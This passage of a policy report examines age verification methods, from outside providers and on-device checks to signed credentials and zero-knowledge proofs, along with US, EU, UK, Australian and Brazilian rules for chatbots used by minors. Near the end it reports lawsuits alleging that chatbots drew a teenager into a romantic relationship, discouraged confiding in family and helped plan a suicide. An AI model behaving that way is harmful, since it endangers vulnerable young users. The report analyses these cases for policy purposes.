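Lavermicocca and colleagues looked at 154 popular pornography sites from Italy, Germany, France and the UK, and found 15 outside providers of age checks. Two of them did most of the checks. The study withholds their names, so they appear in the table as A and B.

| Country | Sites with an age check | Sites using A | Sites using B | Sites offering "double anonymity" |
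|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 69 | 31 | 37 | 40 |
| France | 38 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Germany | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A site can use more than one age-check provider. "Double anonymity" means the provider can't tell what the user is looking at and the site can't learn who she is. Lavermicocca and colleagues say that users mostly can't verify this, because it depends on software and data handling they can't see.

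Provider A ran the age checks on 30 of the 38 French sites that had them. If it recognised returning users, it could follow one person across most of that market, and a single break-in could expose the users of all 30 sites. However, having fewer providers lets a regulator inspect each one more thoroughly.

### Deleting the evidence after the check

The simplest way to reduce the privacy risk is to delete the licence and selfie as soon as the age check is complete. Eighteen American states forbid keeping personal information after such a check, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

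Deletion limits what an intruder can find. A provider that checks 5,000 people a day and deletes their pictures after seven days (the limit for OpenAI's provider, Persona) has pictures of about 35,000 people at any time. If it kept them for a year, it would have pictures of about 1.8 million. But an intruder who stays undetected for months can still copy each day's pictures as they arrive.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. Even if a provider deletes a selfie within seconds, the user is still exposed if she later emails her passport to a support desk to dispute the result. Deleting the images doesn't erase what the provider learned during the check or the record that it took place.

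### Checking on the phone

The phone can also check a user's age itself, by estimating it from a selfie or reading the chip in an identity card, so that apps receive only the result. Lueks and colleagues rank this second, after parental controls and ahead of digital credentials, because it creates few new privacy risks and services can adopt it easily.

The phrase "on the device" can be misleading, though. Rescorla and colleagues expect the phone's maker will more often check the user's age remotely and store the answer on the phone. The maker then sees the user's document or face, as a provider would, but it doesn't have to learn which services the user visits.

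The signal creates a new risk for minors. If any website can check whether a phone's owner is under 18, sites with no age limit and no good reason to know can find out which of their visitors are minors. The phone could request permission each time, but people tire of such prompts and children may not understand them.

Services also have to trust the information a phone sends, which works best if users can't change the phone's software. This favours Apple and Google, and Lueks and colleagues consider the companies' extra market power the main drawback of their own recommendation. The approach doesn't work on computers running Linux, because Linux is open-source and anyone can modify it. The harm from banning such systems to make age checks work would far outweigh the benefit of the checks.

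### How a signed credential proves "over 18"

A digital credential lets a user prove her age without asking the service to trust her phone. The common version works like this:

1. An issuer that knows the student's date of birth, such as a licensing authority or a bank, confirms who she is.
2. It lists facts about her, including her name, her birth date and "over 18". It combines each fact with a random number and turns the pair into a hash, a short code that nobody can work backwards from.
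3. It signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it has. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this issuer signed this exact list.
4. Her phone stores the signed list. A secure chip in the phone also holds a secret key, so that she can't copy the credential to another phone.
5. When a service asks whether she is an adult, the phone sends the signed list, the single fact "over 18" and its random number. The service hashes the fact and the number together, finds the result on the list and checks the signature.

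The service also receives the hashes of her name and birth date, but they are meaningless to it. There are only about 40,000 plausible birth dates for a living person, so without the random numbers a service could hash them all and look for a match.

Selective disclosure lets people show some facts from a credential and hide the rest, but it doesn't hide the credential's signature, which is the same every time and so works like a serial number. Rescorla and colleagues give the example of a man who proves his age to a pornography site and later shows his name at an airport with the same credential. If the site and the airport compared signatures, the site would learn his name.

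If the issuer gives each person a batch of single-use credentials, two services cannot compare credentials to tell that they share a user. But the issuer knows which credentials it gave to whom. If the issuer is a government agency, the government can find out who visited a site by obtaining the site's records. Phones would also have to fetch new batches often, which may suggest to the issuer that their owners use age-restricted services.

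With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves that it has a valid signature from an approved issuer on a credential that includes "over 18", without showing the signature or the credential. In the classic version, the phone first sends a scrambled commitment to its secret, and the service then sends random challenges that the phone can answer reliably only if the claim is true. If a false claim had a one-in-two chance of passing each challenge, it would pass 20 of them about once in a million tries. Online, the phone usually derives the challenges from a hash of its commitment, so it needs to send only one message. Each proof looks different, so the proofs contain nothing that the issuer and the services could match.

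### What the mathematics doesn't fix

The issuer of the credential still sees the user's documents. It can also cancel the credential, so a service needs to check that the credential is still valid. *ShadowPath* (2026) explains that this check can undo the anonymity if it reveals the credential's position in a register, because that position identifies the user at every visit as surely as a serial number would. The paper proposes that the user's phone look up the credential's status and prove the result without revealing the position.

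Most people without documents still have no credentials, and the same is true of people without a suitable phone. Only devices from vetted manufacturers have the secure chip, which rules out some cheap phones and some that privacy-minded people prefer.

Adults can lend their credentials to minors, as they can with other age checks. Fingerprint or face locks make lending harder than a passcode does, but a mother can still unlock her phone for her son. Privacy makes lending harder to detect, because a service that can't connect two proofs can't tell when a whole class of students is using one adult's credential.

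A service can also ask for more than it needs. Once millions of people have a tool for proving facts about themselves, services can easily ask for a name as well as an age. Lueks and colleagues note that the same tool could check nationality or residence status, and that nothing technical restricts it to age.

### How far the EU's app has got

The European Union is making the largest attempt to put this into practice. The European Commission published a blueprint for an age verification app in July 2025 and declared the app "feature ready" on 15 April 2026, according to its *The EU approach to age verification*. The app is free and open-source and shares its technical basis with the digital identity wallets that member states are due to offer by the end of 2026. The European Commission (2026) has urged countries to offer the app by the same date, on its own or inside a wallet. Cyprus, Denmark,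 France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting it.

With the EU's app, a user proves her age once to an issuer her country has approved, such as a bank or post office. Websites then learn only whether she meets the age limit. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) says that each proof works only once, that the issuer is not told where she used it, and that there is no central EU database.

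Those features fit both single-use credentials and zero-knowledge proofs. With single-use credentials, nobody tells the issuer where she went, but the issuer could still find out by comparing records with the website. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues criticised the pilot version for this. In August, a revision announced in the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method, with the ordinary credential as a fallback. The app's privacy will therefore depend on how often it uses the fallback. That same month, EFF reported that the proofs worked only in a demonstration version and were not switched on in the version people were using.

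The launch in April also went badly. The Commission had called the app the "gold standard" for privacy, according to King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). CyberInsider says that within hours, researchers reported flaws that could expose users' biometric data, although the official documentation stated that the app stored no personal data. Publishing the code let outsiders find such flaws quickly, which is a good reason to make software open source and to let outsiders examine it before announcing that it is ready.

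So far the app is mainly for adults-only sites, but the Commission says countries can adapt it to other ages, such as 13. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services and rely on the identity wallets in the long run, according to Burt (2026), *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*.

American efforts are patchier. As of January 2026, people in 14 states could put their driving licence in Apple's digital wallet. Google has proposed creating a zero-knowledge proof directly from a passport's chip, with no separate issuer. Lueks and colleagues caution that this method uses very recent cryptography that other experts have yet to verify.

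### Would a private check satisfy the critics?

Joe Mullin of EFF told Transformer, "There's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive." EFF opposes mandatory checks even with zero-knowledge proofs, and argues that the issuer could track every use of a credential. An issuer could do this with single-use credentials if it obtained services' records, but a well-built zero-knowledge system is designed to prevent it. EFF has a stronger argument that governments could press an issuer to cut someone off, since better cryptography doesn't remove that power.

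More than 400 security researchers have signed an open letter arguing that age checks would do more harm than good even if they were designed with care for privacy. They fear that a centralised identity system would be a single point of failure, open to attack and political abuse. Supporters of the EU app can fairly reply that it has many issuers and keeps the proofs on people's phones, so there is no single store of data to steal. They can add that countries are already requiring checks, and that the usual alternative is to send a passport or selfie to a private company. These replies address the risk of theft better than the risk of political abuse.

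The companies that sell age checks say the privacy problem is already solvable. The Age Verification Providers Association's *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (2026) proposes that chatbots check age only when a conversation turns to a high-risk topic. The check would run on the user's device or delete her data immediately, and neither the chatbot company nor the provider could connect it with her identity. Independent auditors would certify the providers, which is better than relying on the providers' own assurances.

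If age checks happened only when a conversation became risky, most users would never face one, which is a real gain for privacy. But a provider asked to run a check would learn that the user was having a risky conversation, unless the check happened entirely on her device. She might also be asked for a face scan just after mentioning suicide.

Anonymous proofs protect chatbot users less than they protect visitors to a pornography site. Someone with a chatbot account has usually given the company an email address, perhaps a payment card, and months of conversations that may well include her name. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the issuer from learning that she uses the chatbot, but it can't make her anonymous to the company. People who use chatbots without logging in have more privacy to lose, because many would probably create an account if every new session required another proof.

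## What does the law require of AI services that minors use?

COPPA's main weakness is that a company can avoid its duties to children by not finding out which users are children. Newer laws make that harder, either by requiring companies to check ages or by protecting every user whose age they haven't checked. Most of these laws are American. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), and fears a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and does little for minors.

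### Duties that begin once a company knows

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and works much like COPPA. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, regardless of how companies market them. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

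When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law's suicide and self-harm protocol covers all users, but the operator has no extra duties to minors if it doesn't know they are minors.

The main protections in Colorado's HB 26-1263, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026, also depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the law will cover publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), an operator that knows a user is a minor may not offer the minor points or rewards for using the chatbot more. It must take technically feasible measures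 against sexually explicit output and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and give the minor or the minor's parents tools for managing the minor's privacy and account settings.

### Duties to find out

Colorado operators can't avoid these duties by remaining unaware of users' ages, because the same law requires them to estimate those ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. The requirement also covers people without an account, which matters because age prediction works worst for logged-out users.

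California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

How the operator determines age depends on whether the user comes through an app or a website. In an app, it relies on the age bracket that the user's phone sends. On a website, it has to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't a minor. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's draft rules for that law accept face estimation, government documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a birth date that the user types in. This is a little odd, because a typed birth date may be good enough if it reaches the company through the phone but not if the user types it into the website.

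An operator can also exclude minors, and then it only has to check users' ages and publish how it checks them. For a small company, this will often be the cheapest option.

In Australia, whether a chatbot must check users' ages depends on what it can produce. The regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025 that have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require a service to check a user's age before giving access to sexual material or content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. A company can therefore avoid most of the checks by building a chatbot that doesn't produce such material, and anyone can then use it for homework without taking a selfie to prove their age.

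The strictest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's revised text would ban minors from AI companions and require every user of a companion to have an account. On the day the act took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved to be an adult. A typed birth date would not count as proof, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically.

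The GUARD Act defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further conditions. One is that it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT arguably fits that description whenever someone tells it about a break-up. If courts read the definition that way, a ban aimed at simulated romantic partners would also stop teenagers from using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. Companies could pay up to $250,000 for each violation.

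The GUARD Act is still only a bill. In late October 2026, LaCasse described the states as acting in place of the federal government, and Congress has several rival proposals:

- The House passed a package of online child safety measures on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).
- A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on 5 August, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless".
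- Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled a separate chatbot bill in June, the SAFE KIDS Act, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes.

The GUARD Act would leave state laws in force if they protect users at least as well. A broader Senate draft would instead override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

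### What California requires of a chatbot that admits minors

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18. Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess in writing how it could harm minors. The harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must describe its tests, cite the benchmarks and research it consulted, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 apparently needs no assessment until its next substantial update, but most companies update their chatbots so often that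 this exemption will make little difference.

The operator also has to publish a child safety policy that explains, among other things, how it identifies users who are likely to be minors and how it treats them. These policies could reveal more about age prediction than companies publish now, although the law requires only a "high-level description" and doesn't mention error rates.

The crisis protocol has to refer a minor to a suicide hotline or similar service when she needs one. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it has to notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, connect her directly to a crisis line, or do both. The operator must not notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to her, which sensibly protects teenagers whose parents are a danger to them. If it does notify a parent, it has to tell her.

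If the operator knows that a minor has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it has to notify a parent "if practicable". This provision should also have an exception for dangerous parents, but it doesn't. The operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete her account in that time.

The protective defaults are the part that minors will notice most:

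- The chatbot doesn't carry information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- The daily total is at most two hours, across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, so a minor without a linked parent account has to keep them. However, once a minor turns 16, an operator may switch memory on if it has effective safeguards against reinforcing risky conversations. The law also requires a switch that lets parents disable the chatbot completely, but only for users under 16.

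These distinctions are a small step towards the graded limits that Icenogle and colleagues' findings support. There is much less evidence for the time limits. No trial has shown that two hours is safer than three, and a 17-year-old revising for an exam could easily need more. Only a parent can raise the limit, so a teenager who can't ask one can't get more time.

SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors. These include expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming to have feelings, discouraging her from taking breaks, flattering her excessively, encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, helping her hide her use from her parents, and trying to diagnose or treat her unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The chatbot may give her age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Separate provisions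 forbid selling minors' data or using what they say in a chat to target advertising.

SB 1119 requires large operators to get an outside audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. A new chatbot released after that date needs an audit before launch, and so does an update that increases the risk to minors. The operator must send a summary of the audit to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. The bill contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a companion bill about auditors became law. The companion bill became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the version without its own rules on auditors' independence should apply.

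Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Industry groups had lobbied against the costs, and according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, one thought them disproportionate for startups. But the exemption will probably cover many apps built mainly for companionship, including some whose users are more attached to them than most people are to ChatGPT.

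Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company carelessly left the wrong settings on for 10,000 minors, it could owe $50 million. A minor who suffers actual harm can also sue, but must show serious distress if the harm is emotional. Legislators removed two tougher provisions that appear in the version history at CalMatters (2026): punitive damages for families and a general duty to make sure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

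The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's duties to known minors from 1 January 2027, but its own protections start six months later. For those six months, neither law will require break reminders or measures against sexually explicit content for a user the company knows is 14. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout. The duty to check ages has no delayed start, so from January an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone protections that aren't yet in force. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and they could fix it with a short amendment.

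### Duties to everyone whose age is unchecked

New York's S9051B has the widest reach of the state laws described here. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except narrow tools such as customer service bots and systems that businesses use internally. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, which makes it look like another knowledge-based law. But the operator may offer the barred features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor *and* has used an approved method to determine that she isn't one. Everyone else, including an adult who hasn't been through a check, has to get the restricted chatbot. The restricted chatbot may not:

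1. suggest that it is a person or character, real or fictional, who is human, alive or has human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her
3. present anything as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user or agree with her sycophantically
5. raise the subject of her emotions beyond responding directly to what she wrote
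6. use information about her health or personal life that she gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies in regulations
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encourage her to keep their conversations secret, isolate herself or avoid seeking help
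11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that did the things in items 9 to 12, but the earlier items are much broader than they need to be. Read literally, the first would stop a chatbot from playing Lady Macbeth for a student who wants to interview her. The third might stop it from telling the student that it thinks her second paragraph is stronger than her first. The sixth would make it forget by the next day that the student is dyslexic. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

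New York in effect requires chatbots to resemble the plainly artificial one in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Minors will probably feel less close to such chatbots, but the experiment didn't test whether that would make them better off.

S9051B has its own rules for age checks, which apply whenever the state's more detailed regulations are not in effect. A company may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government documents or keep the user anonymous to the company. This is looser than LaCasse's report that one method must work without a government document. A company could comply with two methods that both need a passport, as long as an outside provider hides the user's name from it. People without documents would then have no way to pass the check.

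The company must delete the information it collected for a check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep some. It may not use the information for anything else.

The more detailed regulations come from another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. They take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, so the chatbot law's own rules should apply for at least that law's first 24 days. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark for Age Assurance* (2026), the regulations set standards for accuracy, reliability and privacy without prescribing a technology.

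### Services that minors can reach

Some laws apply to a service simply because minors can use it. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But it doesn't require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

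The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on Article 28 recommend age verification for pornography, gambling and other high-risk services, and less intrusive age estimation for some medium-risk ones. They also advise platforms not to turn on built-in chatbots automatically for minors. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

Article 28 fits chatbots poorly because it covers online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. It applies to a chatbot built into a social network, but probably not to one that only answers individual users in private, even if the private one has far more teenage users.

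The EU's AI Act covers private chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, if this materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company doesn't know that a particular user is a minor and doesn't intend any harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Violations are hard to prove, because a regulator would have to show that a chatbot changed what minors did and that significant harm was likely to follow. The research on companion chatbots so far would rarely support that. The ban is therefore more useful against a toy that dares children to do something dangerous than against a chatbot that flatters them.

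Parliament passed Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023 with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind. It covers chatbots that let users share content with one another, search several websites or generate pornographic images. But its age-check duty for services that publish their own pornography excludes pornography that consists only of text, so the duty may not apply to a private chatbot that writes erotic role-play. The government's plan to restrict minors' use of romantic and sexual chatbots would address this gap, but only once it becomes binding rules.

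Brazil's 2025 children's statute, Law 15,211, has applied since March 2026. It covers digital products aimed at minors or likely to attract them, which should include the popular chatbots. Companies must set the most protective privacy options by default, offer parents supervision tools and stop profiling minors for advertising. Services that offer content unsuitable for minors must use a reliable age check and can't just ask users to state their age. Fines can reach 50 million reais per violation, about $9 million.

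### One chatbot under three state laws

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and plays characters on request. Anyone who enters a birth date can use it on the web, and a 15-year-old has entered a false one that gives her age as 19. The table compares what the company would have to do for her in Colorado and New York from January 2027, and in California from July 2027.

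| | Colorado | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it rely on her birth date? | Probably not, since it has to estimate her age | No | No |
| What does she get before an age check? | The protections that all users get | The restricted chatbot | Minors' protections |
| What changes if the check shows she is 15? | No rewards for use, and limits on sexual content and simulated dependence | Nothing, because the restrictions already apply | Nothing, except that a parent can now adjust the defaults |
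| Can it remember that she was anxious last week? | Nothing in the main duties prevents it | No | Not unless a parent allows it |
| Can it play Romeo? | Yes, if it avoids sexual content and simulated dependence | Apparently not | Yes, if it doesn't court her or claim to be human |
| Must it alert a parent in a crisis? | It needs a crisis protocol, but alerting a parent is not among the main duties | No | It may connect her to a crisis line instead |

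The biggest difference is in the second row. A company that gives people the adult version until it has reason to think they are minors could probably keep doing this in Colorado if its age estimates are good enough. In New York and California, it would have to start people on the version for minors. OpenAI apparently trusts a typed birth date at first, so it would probably need a different approach in those two states.

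These laws also restrict adults. In California, a 40-year-old is limited to two hours a day if the company never checks ages, and the company may lift that limit only once it actually knows he isn't a minor. In New York, he gets a chatbot without opinions until he passes an age check. Many adults will presumably choose the check, so laws that nominally leave a choice between checking ages and protecting everyone may in practice lead to a lot of checking.

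The easiest design for the company is one restricted version that satisfies both New York and California law, given to every user whose age it hasn't checked. It could offer that version only in those two states, but then it would have to find out where users are. The effect of Colorado's law will depend more on how actively the state enforces it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) projects only a minimal workload for the state, which doesn't suggest a large enforcement staff.

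States can also use existing laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks other plaintiffs will probably model their suits on this one, and legislators will probably use it to decide which features to ban, whether or not Florida wins.

### The free-speech challenge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak, and minors have that right too. Courts could strike down a large part of the state laws on this ground.

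Supporters of age checks rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that because states may keep such material from minors, they may also require proof of age. It said adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age. The Court considered the burden on adults' speech incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

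That reasoning works for a chatbot that produces pornography, but much less well for one that explains photosynthesis or offers sympathy about an argument, because minors have a right to receive that speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that minors may not receive. A court that followed *Brown* would apply strict scrutiny to an age check on an ordinary chatbot. The state would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary, and few laws pass that test.

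Giving everyone the minors' version avoids the age check but raises a problem under *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), which held that a state may not reduce adults to reading only what is fit for children. States can answer that adults may take an age check at any time. That answer works only if the check is lawful, so the argument about *Paxton* applies here too.

It's also uncertain whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. When families sued the companion app Character.AI, the company argued that the First Amendment barred their claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* adds that users have a right to receive information, whether or not a machine can be a speaker.

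New York's bans on opinions and flattery are the provisions most vulnerable to a court challenge, because they restrict what a chatbot may express and their limits are unclear. Limits on push notifications, data sales and purchases look much safer, since they regulate how a product works or what a company does with data. California's time limits fall in between. Both states' laws allow a court to strike out one provision and keep the rest, so New York could lose its ban on opinions and still keep its ban on encouraging self-harm.

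Required notices raise a separate problem because the state usually may not force companies to express its views. In November 2025, a federal court blocked Colorado's health warnings for minors on social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The trade group NetChoice (2026) uses that ruling in a complaint against a similar Minnesota law. A notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend than a warning about mental health because it states an undisputed fact about the product.

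NetChoice has two new suits against New York, both about social media. The first, announced on 13 November, challenges mandatory warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The second, reported on 25 November, seeks to block the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The second suit could affect chatbots because the chatbot law, S9051B, borrows that act's rules on age checks. If NetChoice wins, the chatbot law's own rules would apply instead, but a ruling that age checks themselves are unconstitutional would threaten those rules too.

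Courts have not always sided with NetChoice. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while the case continued. The order did not settle whether the law is valid. Companies preparing for January and July 2027 therefore have to build systems to comply with laws that judges may later cut back.

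## How should a chatbot behave once it believes the user is a minor?

A company that believes a user is a minor can refuse to serve them, give them a separate version of its chatbot, or change only how the chatbot handles certain topics, such as sex or self-harm. Many companies combine these approaches. Several of the largest began tightening their rules in late 2025, after families sued over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

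### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and failed to steer him towards help. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

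Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* describes other lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to psychosis and suicide.

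Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but it is much harder to show what the teenager would have done without it, and a settlement doesn't establish this.

The evidence about Meta is firmer in one respect because it comes from the company's own rules. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta removed statements from its internal content standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children. The old standards show what Meta was willing to allow, but not how often its chatbots had such interactions.

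### Turning minors away

The companies now differ a lot in what they offer a 9-year-old and a 15-year-old who are honest about their age:

| Company | 9-year-old | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | No account | No account |
| Character.AI | No account | Interactive stories, but no open-ended chat since November 2025 |
| Meta | No account | A general assistant; in January 2026 Meta announced that it would withdraw its AI characters from teenagers until it had a new version |
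| Google (Gemini) | An account that a parent supervises and can switch off | Her own account, with extra limits for teenagers |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | No account | ChatGPT for Teens |

Anthropic has the strictest rule. It flags conversations in which users say they are under 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, according to Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction*. The rule covers Anthropic's own app, but other companies may build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. A 15-year-old might therefore still use Claude through a tutoring service.

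A company that refuses minors doesn't have to work out what is safe for a 15-year-old. This is a good reason for an app like Character.AI to refuse them, because its main attraction is long, emotional role-play and little would be left after the company removed everything risky. It's a weaker reason for a general assistant to do so, because a minor who loses access loses help with chemistry and answers about her health.

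Refusal also gives minors a strong reason to hide their age, and an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses her account. Refusal can also come just when a user needs help. If a girl writes that she is 15 and hasn't eaten for two days, the company has grounds to close her account, but she should at least get a helpful answer first.

OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI with protections, and it has a commercial interest in that answer. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) describes OpenAI's blueprint for lawmakers as an attempt to get ahead of criticism while senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors.

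### A separate version or different rules by topic

A separate version for minors is easy for parents to understand and for outsiders to test. But it treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old much alike, and a teenager whom the service classifies as an adult doesn't get that version.

Rules by topic can work even if the service has the wrong age on file, because the chatbot can respond to what the user has just told it. A 15-year-old asking about the causes of the First World War would notice no difference from the adult version. But these rules rely on the model to recognise a sensitive topic and handle it well in every reply, even late in a long conversation.

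ChatGPT for Teens combines the two. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. It isn't a separate app or model. OpenAI also offers a set of teen-safety policies to other developers, who can use them to apply similar rules in their own products.

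### What OpenAI's rules require

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect.

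These commitments can conflict. Putting safety first might mean refusing to discuss drugs with a 17-year-old, while treating her like a teenager might mean explaining honestly what ecstasy does. OpenAI resolves some of this by naming areas where the model should take extra care, including self-harm, romantic role-play, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. If a teenager is in imminent danger, the model should urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

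OpenAI updated the principles for the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The model should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage her to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also shouldn't pretend to have a body or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic.

Read literally, the last rule could stop a student from rehearsing the murder scenes in *Macbeth* with ChatGPT. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, put the rule even more broadly in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), saying that the model "should not role-play with a teen". That would also rule out practising for a job interview or practising how to order a meal in French. The narrower version in the Model Spec makes more sense.

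The rule about feelings is consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which young people felt closer to a chatbot that claimed to care about them. But teenagers can make ChatGPT's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic in the settings. Torney and Radesky point out that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is told to say about itself.

### Homework, quiet hours and parents

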